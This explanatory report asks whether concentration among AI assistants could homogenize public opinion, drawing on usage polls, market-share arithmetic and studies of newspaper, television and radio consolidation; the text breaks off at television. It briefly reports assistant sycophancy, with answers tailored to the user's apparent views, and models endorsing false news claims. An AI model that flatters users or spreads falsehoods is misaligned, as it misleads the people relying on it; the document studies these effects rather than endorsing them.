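# Could concentrated AI assistants homogenize public opinion, and how would we detect it?

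## What it would mean for public opinion to become more alike

Opinion homogenization is a decrease in how much opinions vary across a population. Researchers have looked for this effect in newspaper chains, national broadcasting, search engines and social media feeds, and AI assistants are the newest possible cause. These include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the AI-written answers that search engines now place above their links. An assistant gives people a single answer in its own words, instead of links to many authors who may disagree with one another.

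Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) make the general case for concern in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. They argue that language models, the systems behind AI assistants, learn to predict likely text, so their output favors common phrasings and common views. People who write and think with the models' help drift toward that output, which makes human writing as a whole favor them too. The paper reports convergence among real writers on Reddit and in scientific papers, but mostly in style. Whether opinions on news, history and politics also converge is a separate and harder question.

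### Who asks assistants about news and politics

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, about half of US adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used one every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Only 13% used one to get news, but six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear without the reader choosing to consult an assistant.

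Other figures for news use in the United States run from 7% to 46%, mostly because the polls word the question differently. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports a May 2026 Gallup poll in which 7% of people relied on AI tools for news and information a great deal or a fair amount, and 57% did not use them for news at all. In Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), 4% of adults often got news from a chatbot, 15% sometimes, 20% rarely and 61% never. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46% used AI for news at least occasionally. The polls are broadly consistent, with around four in ten American adults getting some news from an assistant and fewer than one in ten relying on it much.

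About 56% of US adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026). In Britain, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. Before the local and devolved elections of May 2026, the share was 20% of adults, according to polling for the think tank Demos reported by Local Government Lawyer. The poll surveyed 2,005 adults (Opinium, *AI, elections and online misinformation*). Its question also covered AI search, which may account for part of the rise.

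Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use is higher among the youngest adults (17%, against 5% of the oldest) and among people who place themselves very far to the left (16%) or right (15%). People far from the average contribute most to the spread of opinion, so if assistants drew them toward the middle, the spread would shrink faster than the small audience suggests. However, they may also be the people least willing to change their views.

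Many of these users want more than headlines. The Reuters Institute found that asking a follow-up question was the most common news use (42% of users), and a third asked a chatbot to judge whether a source was reliable. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), voters described turning to chatbots for minor races that get little press coverage, where they have few other accounts to compare with the chatbot's. This use of chatbots is new, and the web was once at a similar stage. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 4% of US voters looked for political information online in 1996, 18% in 2000 and 29% in 2004.

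### How few companies answer them

Antitrust officials at the US Department of Justice measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. They square each firm's market share in per cent and add up the squares. A monopolist gives 100² = 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1% each give 100. The officials call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) lists shares of worldwide visits to the websites of seven large assistants in October 2026, as the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb estimated them. ChatGPT took 56.6% of the visits and Gemini took 24.7%. Claude came third with 11.7%, well ahead of DeepSeek at 3.5% and Grok at 1.9%, while Microsoft Copilot (0.7%) and Perplexity (0.8%) each stayed below one per cent. So the index is

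56.6² + 24.7² + 11.7² + 3.5² + 1.9² + 0.8² + 0.7² ≈ 3,968,

more than twice the threshold. Dividing 10,000 by it gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, about two and a half. The same sum on the US shares, where ChatGPT has 62.9%, comes to about 4,458.

Concentration has been falling, though. In October 2025, when ChatGPT still had 73.1% of visits, the index was about 5,577. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) describes the change as fragmentation into a "three-way race", with Gemini gaining the most. The ranking also varies by country. In September 2026, Gemini was slightly ahead of ChatGPT in Italy, and DeepSeek took 73% of the seven assistants' visits in China, where domestic products outside the list are larger still.

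These numbers are a rough guide to which assistants answer people's questions about politics. They leave out Meta AI, which runs inside Meta's own apps, and miss most use of Gemini on phones and Copilot inside Windows. They also count a visit to fix a spreadsheet the same as a visit to ask about a war. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* suggests from browsing patterns that Claude and Copilot users are concentrated in professional settings, so Claude's share of news questions may well be smaller than its share of visits. Use looks less concentrated when measured by people instead of visits. In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI, with overlap between them. But in the OECD's data from 37 countries, people who visited some other chatbot site almost always visited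 ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini too.

Officials start to worry about mergers and competition at the 1,800 threshold. Nobody has established a comparable threshold for opinion, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same number.

### What has to happen between supply and opinion

For concentration among AI assistants to narrow the range of public opinion reliably, four conditions must hold together. A few suppliers must serve a large share of users. Their assistants must give similar answers to similar questions. Users' opinions must shift toward those answers. Those shifts must also last and add up across the population, instead of fading or cancelling out. If users' opinions do not shift, or if all users later return to their earlier views, public opinion stays as varied as it was, however concentrated the supply.

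For AI assistants to homogenize public opinion, their answers must be similar both across companies and across users. If three companies served everybody and each company's assistant took its own line on a disputed question, users would gather around three positions, and the spread of opinion could widen or narrow depending on where those positions lay. Assistants also show sycophancy, a tendency to adapt an answer to the view the user seems to hold. A sufficiently sycophantic assistant would give every camp its own opinions back, even if one company served the whole world. Homogenization could also happen without concentration, if the assistants of twenty small companies all gave the same answer. Concentration matters mainly because it makes similar answers more likely, and because one company's decision about how its assistant answers then reaches a very large public at once.

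The pull, written λ, is the fraction of the distance between a person's opinion and the assistant's position that the person moves after exposure. If someone at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 hears an answer at 5 and ends up at 7.7, they have moved 0.3 points toward a position 3 points away, so λ = 0.1. λ is zero if the person does not move and negative if they move away from the assistant's position.

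The change also has to last. People whose opinions shift but drift back within days don't contribute to a lasting change, and neither do those whom friends, relatives and television pull back to their earlier views. The effect could also reach people who have never used a chatbot, through conversations with people who have, which researchers call spillover.

All four conditions concern an assistant's default behaviour, meaning how it answers when the user has changed no settings and given no instructions about viewpoint. Its maker sets much of this behaviour in training, and more through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's question. Metaxa and Engler collect the companies' stated aims. Anthropic seeks "political even-handedness", and OpenAI holds that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Google at first restricted Gemini's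 answers about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and later moved toward giving both sides.

An assistant's default response can be a refusal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter, photographed a long ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude at first refused to say. Adam Johnson, the West Virginian at the centre of the NPR story, had once got a flat refusal from ChatGPT when politics came up. In September 2026 it still would not tell him how to vote, but it offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose. Either OpenAI had changed the default in between, or the same default produces different replies to different openings. Both possibilities make it hard to describe a single answer that the public receives.

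An assistant that refuses to answer gives the user no position to move toward. An even-handed answer can narrow opinion without taking a side, because someone has chosen which two sides to present and which facts to put first, and a user who holds a third position will find it missing. But an answer that states each camp's best case fairly may leave both camps' views unchanged, or introduce people to arguments they had not met.

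Defaults are also becoming less uniform. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of past conversations in 2024, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others followed. An assistant with memory may draw on a user's job, location, preferences and earlier chats even when the user gives no instruction about viewpoint, so its default includes some tailoring. Johnson noticed this in his own use and said ChatGPT "is just kind of a people pleaser".

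### Spread, average and polarization

The usual measure of spread is the variance. Take N people with opinions x₁ to x_N on a numerical scale, and let μ be their average. The variance is the average squared distance from μ:

σ² = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

Homogenization here means that the variance of opinion, σ², falls. Its square root, the standard deviation (SD) σ, has the advantage of being in the same units as the opinion scale.

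A shift in average opinion does not by itself make people's opinions more alike. If everyone in a group moved one point toward favouring a carbon tax, the mean μ would rise by one, but the variance σ² would stay the same because the distances between people would not change. If people on both sides instead moved toward the middle by equal amounts, σ² would fall and μ would stay the same. Researchers who compare only the average opinion of assistant users with that of non-users would therefore find a large effect if users had shifted in the first way, and would miss the convergence if they had shifted in the second.

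Polarization causes more confusion, because people often treat it as the opposite of homogenization. It means that opinions, or feelings toward the other side, concentrate in opposed camps. To see how the two can rise together, split the population into groups, say by party, where group j has a share wⱼ of the people, an average μⱼ and an SD of σⱼ. Then

σ² = Σ wⱼσⱼ² + Σ wⱼ(μⱼ − μ)²

The left-hand sum is the within-group variance, which comes from disagreement among members of the same group. The right-hand sum is the between-group variance, which comes from the distance between the groups' averages.

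Suppose two equally large groups are measured on a scale from 0 to 10. At the start their averages are 4 and 6, and the SD inside each group is 2. The overall average is 5 and each group's average is one point from it, so the between-group part of the variance is 1² = 1. The within-group part is 2² = 4. Some years later the averages are 3 and 7, and the SD inside each group has fallen to 1.

| | Group averages | SD inside each group | Within-group variance | Between-group variance | Total variance |
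|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 4 and 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Later | 3 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The total is 5 both times, so anyone who tracked only the total would see no change. But the members of each group now agree with each other far more, and the groups are twice as far apart. The share of disagreement that lies between the groups has risen from one fifth to four fifths.

Assistants could plausibly cause this kind of change. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces the way a user already leans. If it did so for everyone, and tuned its replies to the typical view of the user's camp, the members of each camp would become more alike while the camps moved further apart. If it instead gave everyone the same even-handed answer, differences would shrink both within and between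 camps. Researchers therefore need to report differences within groups and between groups separately. The choice of groups also matters. Grouping people by country instead of party could reveal that an assistant reduces the differences between nations while leaving disagreements within each nation unchanged.

### Counting positions

Variance needs a scale, and many questions have none. People who disagree about why a war began hold different explanations, and no explanation lies "between" two others. For such cases the natural measure is the effective number of positions. If pₖ is the share of people who hold position k, the entropy is

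H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

and the effective number is exp(H). When five explanations have 20% of the public each, it is exactly 5. When one has 80% and the other four have 5% each, it is about 2.2, even though all five survive. It plays the same role for opinions that the "two and a half equal firms" played for suppliers, with somewhat more weight on the small ones.

The effective number of opinions and the variance can move in opposite directions. If a population is spread evenly over the eleven points from 0 to 10, the variance is 10 and the effective number is 11. If half of the people then move to 0 and half to 10, the variance rises to 25, the most this scale allows, while the effective number falls to 2, because everyone now holds one of two opinions at opposite ends of the scale.

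Neither measure is very sensitive to changes in rare views, which are often what people have in mind when they worry about conformity. A further measure is the share of people who hold minority views. One workable version lists every position that fewer than 10% of people hold at the start, then tracks the combined share of that fixed list. Suppose five explanations start at 40, 35, 15, 7 and 3%, and later stand at 50, 37, 10, 2 and 1%. The effective number falls by about a fifth, from 3.7 to 2.9, while the minority share falls from 10% to 3%. The list stays fixed because a view that grew from 9% to 11% would otherwise drop off it and look like a loss of dissent. The drawback is that this measure needs a large sample. In a survey of 1,000 people, 1% is ten respondents, so a few chance answers can make a small view seem to double or vanish.

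### Agreement on facts and agreement on values

Convergence looks the same on all of these measures whatever the question is about, but people judge it differently depending on whether the question has a correct answer. If a population that used to give very different figures for a country's unemployment rate comes to agree on the correct one, the spread has fallen and most people would call it learning. If the same population comes to agree on whether the state owes the unemployed a living, the spread has also fallen, but the population has lost dissent on a question that statistics can't settle.

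The trial by Luettgau and colleagues measured factual beliefs and political views separately. In it, 1,147 UK residents researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy), some with a chatbot and some with an internet search engine. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with true and false claims and with progressive and conservative statements. One short research session raised belief in the true claims and lowered belief in the false ones, to practically the same degree with either tool. It also moved political views somewhat toward the progressive statements, and again the chatbot and the search engine did not differ. These estimates describe average movement, so they don't show whether participants' opinions became more alike.

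Convergence on a factual question is good only if people converge on the right answer. Metaxa and Engler cite a late-2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, in which ten leading models endorsed false news claims 35% of the time. The mistakes people make on their own vary, and others can notice them. But if millions of people take the same mistake from the same assistant, their beliefs become more alike, just as they would if they had all learned something true.

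Convergence on values is not always a loss either. Almost nobody now defends slavery, and few regret that. The important question seems to be whether people came to agree by weighing reasons or because they kept meeting only one framing. Sourati and colleagues also worry about which views people converge on. In their account, the narrowing is not toward a neutral centre, because the training text over-represents English-speaking and better-off populations. They think a varied public solves problems better, and anyone who agrees will count the narrowing as a loss even if no single resulting opinion is objectionable.

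Policy questions are the hardest cases because they mix factual beliefs with values. A person's view on raising the minimum wage depends on how many jobs they think would be lost and on how much they care about those jobs compared with higher pay. Suppose the variance of opinion on the policy is 5, with 2 coming from different beliefs about job losses and 3 from different values, and the two sources are independent. If everybody learned the same accurate estimate of job losses, the variance would fall to 3 without any change in values. A fall to 2 would mean that values had converged as well. Researchers cannot tell these outcomes apart if they ask only for people's opinions on the policy. They also need to ask about each person's factual beliefs in the same survey, both before and after the change in opinion.

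## What common ownership does to news content

Concentration among suppliers can narrow public opinion only if it makes their content more alike. Researchers have tested whether this happens in newspapers and television, where large companies have bought hundreds of independent outlets. Ho and Quinn, in *Viewpoint Diversity and Media Consolidation* (2009), use the term "convergence hypothesis" for the prediction that it does. For decades, that prediction was a main argument for limiting how many outlets one company may own.

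### Why a chain might standardize, or might not

A company with stations in fifty cities can produce a segment on national politics once and air it in all of them, while a story about one city's school board is useful only in that city. Sharing content therefore saves the most money on national subjects, as Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2026) point out in *Media Consolidation*. An owner may also have political aims, and a chain lets that owner set one editorial line for many audiences.

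The argument that common ownership increases variety is that an owner gains nothing by competing with itself. Suppose 700 of a town's 1,000 newspaper readers will buy only a conservative paper and the other 300 will buy only a liberal one. Two rival publishers would both print conservative papers, because each would get half of the 700 conservative readers, and 350 is more than the 300 a liberal paper would attract. A publisher who owned both papers would make one of them liberal and sell to all 1,000 readers. Ho and Quinn call this monopoly diversification.

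That argument applies only to outlets with the same audience. Stations in fifty different cities do not take viewers from one another, so their owner has no such reason to vary them. Martin and colleagues give another reason a chain might still invest in local news. National channels cannot match local news, and although it is expensive to make, a large chain can more easily pay for it and charge advertisers for the viewers it attracts. Theory alone does not show which of these forces is stronger.

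### Three chains that bought American stations

Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray now control about 40% of the US television stations that produce news. They bought more than 200 stations between 2010 and 2020, at different times in different cities, which gave Martin and colleagues a natural experiment. Using transcripts from 723 stations between 2013 and 2019, they counted how often each newscast mentioned local places and local politicians.

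They compared each station's change after a purchase with the change at stations that had not changed hands, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose mentions of local places fall from 15 to 12 per newscast at the station with a new owner, and from 16 to 14.5 at the other stations in the same city. The estimated effect of the purchase is then −3 − (−1.5) = −1.5 mentions. Their strictest version of the comparison is, in essence,

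yₛₜ = Σ β_g Post_gₛₜ + γₜXₛ + δₛ + δₘₜ + εₛₜ

Here yₛₜ is the number of local mentions per newscast at station s in month t, and Post equals 1 once chain g owns the station. The term δₛ absorbs lasting differences between stations, and δₘₜ absorbs anything that affects every station in media market m in month t, such as a flood or a mayoral election. Xₛ holds the station's advertising and ratings in 2010, whose effects may vary by month, and εₛₜ is the error. Each chain has its own β_g, so the researchers could check whether the three buyers behaved alike. The method assumes that, without the purchase, local coverage at the purchased stations would have changed in parallel with coverage at the others. Until the sale, coverage at the stations Sinclair and Nexstar bought followed much the same path as at other stations, which supports the assumption.

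| Buyer | Mentions of local places per newscast (about 15 at the start) | Advertising time | News ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair | down 1.5 | up 6.3% | no change |
| Nexstar | up 1 to 1.4 | up 3.9% | weak evidence of a small rise |
| Gray | no significant change | no clear change | no change |

Sinclair cut local coverage by about 10%, and Nexstar raised it by a similar amount. By the third year, Sinclair's cut had grown to about 18% of the starting level. Mentions of local politicians changed in the same directions but by a larger proportion, 30 to 40%. Sinclair and Nexstar stations also added advertising equal to almost one more 30-second spot in each half hour of news.

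The two chains bought similar kinds of station, and the estimates differ even within the same market, so their choice of stations does not explain the gap. Martin and colleagues suggest that the owners' aims explain it, though three companies are too few to test this. A family with openly conservative views controls Sinclair, while Nexstar has no controlling shareholder and its political action committee splits its donations evenly between the parties.

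Their count of place names measures how local a newscast is, but not whether stations in different cities aired the same stories or framed them the same way.

### Why viewers stayed and knowledge did not move

Few, if any, viewers left the stations that cut local news after Sinclair bought them, although those who valued it had reason to leave. The researchers could rule out a fall in ratings of more than about 2.7%. One explanation is that viewers had no easy way to notice the change of owner, because the anchors, airtimes, station branding and entertainment programs usually stayed the same. Whatever the cause, an owner whose audience stays can change the content without losing much revenue.

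Martin and colleagues then asked whether the purchases changed what people knew. They used a national survey of roughly 50,000 voters per election cycle to measure whether people had heard of their representative in the House, could say whether they approved of that representative, and had a preference in the House race. They found no consistent effect of any chain's arrival in a market.

People do learn about their representatives from local television news. Television markets and congressional districts have different borders, which the researchers used to test this. Stations give more time to a representative whose district contains more of their viewers. Among people in the same district, those in parts that better matched their television market saw more coverage of their representative and knew more about that person.

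The researchers therefore favor a second explanation, that the effect was diluted across the market. Most markets have three or four stations that produce news, and US rules generally kept one owner from controlling more than one of the four most-watched stations in a market. A purchase changed only one newscast. If it lowered some measure of knowledge by four points among the station's own viewers, and a quarter of the people in the market watched that station, the market average would fall by one point. Detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes about sixteen times as many respondents. The survey did not record which station people watched, so the researchers could not analyze each station's viewers separately. But where Sinclair's stations had above-average ratings, its arrival was associated with lower knowledge on two of the three questions.

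For this reason, Martin and colleagues warn against treating the result as a case for looser rules. Dilution would also apply to AI assistants, because most people still get most of their news elsewhere. It would protect the public less as people get more of their news from assistants, since the leading assistant has a larger share of its market than one television station usually has of a city's news audience.

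### Sinclair's politics

In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) had earlier studied a single purchase, Sinclair's takeover in September 2017 of the Bonten Media Group's stations, ten of which produced their own news. They split the 2017 newscasts of 743 stations into 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes and used a statistical model to sort them by topic. After the sale, the share of time on national politics rose by about three percentage points at the Bonten stations compared with their competitors in the same cities, an increase equal to about a quarter of the average station's share. The share for local politics fell by about one and a half points.

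They also measured slant, the political leaning of the wording, by comparing segments on national politics with speeches in Congress. They scored it on a scale from −1 to 1 that political scientists use for legislators. Local stations differ little on this scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Before the sale, the Bonten stations were about 0.012 to the left of their local competitors. Afterward they moved about 0.023 to the right, roughly one standard deviation, and ended up about 0.011 to the right of those competitors. Stations Sinclair already owned were 0.010 to the right of their local competitors.

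These numbers are small and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that common ownership made news more similar across cities but not within them. The Bonten stations came to resemble the rest of Sinclair's chain. Within each city, the station's slant moved from one side of its competitors to the other and ended up about as far from them as before, so someone who switched between local channels would have found about as wide a range of slant.

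Sinclair's motive could have been political or financial. Martin and McCrain reasoned that a company trying to help Republicans would have played down President Trump's scandals. Sinclair's stations covered them more, and coverage of foreign policy, whose stories can also air in any city, rose about as much. Coverage of crime, which a conservative owner might want but which needs local reporters, did not rise. This pattern fits cost saving, though the rightward shift in wording suggests that politics played some part. Sinclair also required its stations to air finished commentary segments, called "must-runs".

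University of Colorado researchers, by contrast, found no clear conservative shift in coverage at six stations in Nebraska, Montana and California after Sinclair bought them. According to CU Boulder's *Media consolidation takes toll on local news but doesn’t necessarily bias coverage*, they analyzed 346,586 stories that the stations posted over six years, before and after the change in ownership. The stations covered party politics less than before. Their output also fell steeply, with one Montana station going from 410 stories a week to 160, while syndicated stories from other markets kept increasing.

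The two results are compatible if owners change wording more than subjects. The Colorado team asked which issues the stations covered, while Martin and McCrain asked whose vocabulary the stations used. Commentary that Sinclair required on air might also be mostly absent from the stories that stations posted. Some news directors reportedly ran it when few people were watching. Martin and McCrain had many more stations and a comparison group in the same cities, so their evidence on slant deserves more weight, although it covers only the first months after one purchase. Other researchers have since linked Sinclair's ownership to viewers' attitudes and to presidential vote shares.

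### Newspapers after a merger

Ho and Quinn studied opinions more directly. They collected more than 1,600 editorial positions that 25 leading American newspapers took on divided Supreme Court decisions between 1988 and 2004. Each editorial sided with the majority or the minority of the justices, so the researchers could place the newspapers on the same scale as the justices. They then looked for changes in the newspapers' positions on that scale around the five purchases and mergers in their sample.

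In the study, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Arizona Republic* and the *San Francisco Chronicle* kept their editorial positions after larger companies bought them. The editorial positions of the *Boston Globe* and the *New York Times* had been indistinguishable, but they moved apart after the Times company bought the *Globe*, with the *Times* clearly liberal and the *Globe* nearer the center.

Atlanta, the fifth case, produced both results. The *Journal* and the *Constitution* had the same owner but separate editorial boards, and their positions diverged sharply during the 1990s. After the owner merged the boards in 2001, the combined paper took positions between those of its predecessors. Since the owner was the same throughout, this convergence seems to have come from the change in who wrote the editorials. According to an account Ho and Quinn wrote for Stanford Law School, the merged board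 found it so hard to agree that around 2006 the paper gave up unsigned editorials. It ran columns by individual liberal and conservative writers instead, which gave readers used to one side both sides in the same paper.

The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker objected that five mergers are a small sample and that news reporting may matter more than editorials. Ho and Quinn (2009), in *The Role of Theory and Evidence in Media Regulation and Law*, defended the study as better than anecdotes about powerful proprietors, and repeated that mergers do not inevitably cause convergence or divergence. Baker also argued that spreading ownership among many people guards against the rare owner who uses a media empire to do serious harm. Studying more ordinary mergers would not answer this objection, because they provide little evidence of how likely or how bad that harm would be.

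### Owners against audiences

A newspaper's owner may affect its slant less than its readers do. Gentzkow and Shapiro (*What Drives Media Slant?*, 2010) scored 433 American daily newspapers by whether their news stories used phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. In 2005, for instance, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said them 35 and 195 times.

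Newspapers leaned the way their readers did. Differences in readers' politics explained an estimated 22% of the variation in slant among papers in the same state, while differences between owners explained about 4%, which was not distinguishable from zero. Newspapers with the same owner resembled one another, but mostly because chains tend to buy papers in the same region. The correlation between a paper's slant and that of its sister papers fell from 0.29 to 0.09 once the economists accounted for the state and how the local area voted. They concluded that putting every newspaper under a single owner would reduce the variance of slant by only about 4%.

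In the model, this is because a newspaper that moved one standard deviation away from the slant its readers preferred would lose roughly 18% of its variable profit, though that estimate is imprecise. An owner who printed the same line everywhere would therefore earn less in every town that disagreed with it.

This seems to contradict the Sinclair studies, but Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how much owners matter on average across hundreds of newspapers, and a few owners with strong views can have large effects without raising that average much. The two also noted that owners may shape coverage of subjects in which they have a financial stake, such as media ownership laws. More importantly, their argument relies on readers leaving when they dislike the content, whereas television viewers hardly left at all. Martin and McCrain point out that people watch local news for weather, sports and crime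 as well as politics, so a change in the politics alone may not drive them away.

The same question arises for AI assistants. A company that fears losing users has a reason to give them answers they find agreeable, and a chatbot can tailor its answers to each person, where a newspaper could only suit a town. Sycophancy is the extreme form of this tailoring. But if users come for help with email or homework and stay regardless of how the assistant answers political questions, the company is free to give everyone the same political answers.

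### A takeover in France

Evidence from France shows how far an owner can change content when staff do not resist. *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2024) classifies the political guests on 2.1 million French television and radio shows from 2002 to 2020 by party family. Thousands of hosts moved between channels during those years. Their guest lists changed at once, whereas they should have stayed much the same if hosts chose guests according to their own views. After accounting for news events and elections, the paper attributes around 80% of the difference between channels in their guests' political camps to channel-level decisions, and less than 10% to the mix of hosts each channel employed.

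In 2015 the billionaire Vincent Bolloré, whom the French press compares to Rupert Murdoch, took control of the company behind three television channels. Radical-right guests' share of speaking time then rose by 5.53 percentage points relative to channels that had not changed owner, where it was 7.6%. *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found an increase of close to 15 points on the news channel CNews by 2019–20.

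After the change of owner, the probability that a host stayed on a channel fell by 15 percentage points from a base of 51%, and the hosts who stayed invited guests who fitted the new editorial line. *Political Bias in the Media* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2025) adds salary data and finds that this compliance cost the new owner almost nothing. The case is better evidence that an owner can change what a channel broadcasts than that common ownership makes the press uniform. A political camp that had been nearly absent from some channels gained airtime, so the range of views across French television may have widened.

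### Limits on ownership in 2026

Regulators can limit who owns outlets or what the outlets broadcast. French law requires each channel to represent a range of political opinion. Channels could partly avoid this requirement by inviting commentators who were not politicians, because their airtime did not count. In February 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the regulator Arcom must consider the opinions of everyone who appears on a channel (CEPR's *Preserving media pluralism*). Arcom has since issued CNews a formal notice over plurality of opinion (Arcom's *Plurality of thought and opinion*).

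The United States relied more on ownership rules. No company could hold stations reaching more than 39% of the national television audience in total. In 2004 Congress excluded this cap from the regular reviews that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, makes of its other ownership rules (Hornak, 2021, *Media Consolidation & Political Polarization*). On August 6, 2026, the FCC voted to repeal the cap. The final rule, published on November 12, replaces it with a case-by-case review of purchases that the cap would have blocked (Federal Register, 2026).

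Critics argue that the FCC has no authority to lift the national ownership cap, while its chairman, Brendan Carr, says the change lets the agency judge mergers on their merits (Roll Call, *FCC opens door to larger local broadcast ownership groups*, 2026). At the time of the vote, legal disputes were still holding up Nexstar's $6.2 billion merger with Tegna, another station owner (Cobb and Manfredi, *FCC Votes to Repeal National Broadcast Ownership Cap*, 2026). The repeal affects how many cities one chain can serve, but the study by Martin and colleagues suggests that competition within each city did more to protect voters' knowledge.

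In its 2002 ownership review, the FCC adapted the Herfindahl index, which antitrust officials use to measure market concentration, into a "diversity index" meant to show when a merger threatened the variety of views. A federal appeals court rejected the index as unjustified.

### What concentration predicts by itself

The index does have a meaning for opinion under two strong assumptions. Suppose each owner takes a single political position in everything it publishes, and owners choose their positions independently, with variance τ². If owner i serves a fraction sᵢ of the audience, the expected spread of positions across that audience is

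τ² (1 − Σ sᵢ²)

and Σ sᵢ² is the HHI divided by 10,000. With a great many small owners the spread is close to τ². At the worldwide HHI of 3,968 for assistants, it is about 60% of that. With one owner it is zero. The variance of the audience's average position is τ² Σ sᵢ², so it increases by exactly as much as the spread decreases. Concentration therefore narrows the range of positions on offer and makes the average depend more on the choices of a few people.

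Evidence from news media shows where the formula's assumptions fail. One owner can run outlets with different positions, as in Atlanta before the boards merged, or adapt each outlet to its readers, as newspaper chains seem to do. Both make content more varied than the formula implies. Different owners may also make similar choices because they buy the same stories or want the same customers, which makes content less varied.

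Some effects of ownership are fairly predictable. A chain has a financial reason to reuse content, an owner who wants a different editorial line can usually get staff to follow it, and two of the three American chains added advertising. But whether local coverage rises or falls, and whether a station's politics change at all, depends on the owner, and could not have been predicted just from knowing that a large chain had bought the station.

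## Whether shared broadcasts made audiences more alike

Audiences that receive the same content do not necessarily become more alike. When large chains bought American television stations, for instance, voters knew about as much about their representatives as before. The early years of national radio are a better test, because within a few years a very mixed population began to receive the same programs, and people had few other sources of news or entertainment from outside their own area.

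### National radio and immigrant families

In the early 1920s American radio was local. Most stations were too weak to reach far beyond their own town, and some in Chicago made programs for particular ethnic groups. NBC and CBS built national networks between 1926 and 1929. By 1929 NBC had 56 affiliated stations and CBS had 27. Each network's affiliates carried the same shows and advertisements, often live from New York or Chicago. Critics feared that the culture of the northeastern cities would displace small-town culture. Industry and government leaders hoped the networks would unify a country that had taken in about 30 million European immigrants since 1850.

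Russo (2024), in *Media and Assimilation*, used complete census records from 1870 to 1940 to follow what happened to immigrants as the radio networks arrived. The strongest stations were in big cities, where immigrants' lives were changing for many other reasons, so Russo used differences in signal caused by the soil between each antenna and each county. AM radio waves travel farther over some soils than others, so otherwise similar counties received the networks at different strengths, almost at random. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in network signal.

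| Outcome | Whom it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Married to someone born in the US | Immigrant men aged 15 to 35 | up 6 percentage points |
| Became a US citizen | Immigrant men over 20 | up 2.5 points |
| Foreignness of first name, on an index from 0 to 100 | Newborn sons of two immigrant parents | down about 5 from an average of 55 |
| Speaks English | Immigrant men who had arrived within five years | up 8 points |

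The change in names is about what one would expect if a family had arrived ten years earlier. Effects on women were in the same direction but mostly smaller, with intermarriage up 3 points. Immigrants aged 35 or over, most of whom had married before the networks existed, were no more likely to have an American-born spouse, which supports the view that radio caused the change. The effects were barely visible in the 1930 census and reached full size by 1940. The result for English is less certain, because the 1940 census did not ask about English and the networks had been fully running for only about a year in 1930. Russo had no records of who listened, so the estimates include people who never tuned in, and the effect on listeners was probably larger.

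An earlier version of this work, Russo's *Mass Media and Cultural Homogenization* (2020), tests more directly whether shared content mattered. It measures how often parents chose one of the ten names that were most popular among native-born white Americans at the start of the century. Once a network station reached their town, immigrant parents were 6% more likely to give a son such a name. The effect on native-born white parents was about a sixth as large, and Black parents were almost 4% more likely to choose one for a son. Stations that belonged to no network also brought radio into people's homes but had little or no effect, so the shared programs seem to have mattered more than radio itself.

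Differences between groups shrank because the families who began furthest from the common pattern moved toward it the most. Names probably also became less varied overall, because every group chose more often from the same short list.

Part of the explanation may be that listeners copied people they admired. Baseball was among the most popular programs, and Russo found that immigrant parents with a stronger network signal were 3.2 points more likely to name a son after a player whose surname suggested the same ancestry as theirs. They also favored the names of players having a good season and avoided those of players having a bad one. AI assistants have no obvious counterpart to admired players such as Joe DiMaggio, so if assistants make people more alike, they will probably do so in some other way.

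These outcomes are cultural and don't measure political opinion. A naturalized citizen with an American wife and a son called William could still hold any view of the New Deal. Russo cites other research which found that radio in the same period moved political attitudes in opposite directions. Some famous hosts spread racist and antisemitic views, while progressive programs made listeners more favorable to civil rights.

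### Television and the distance between counties

The share of American households with a television rose from almost zero in the late 1940s to roughly 80% in the late 1950s. Television offered even less choice than radio. The average market had three stations in 1965, and the three big networks showed much the same kind of program.

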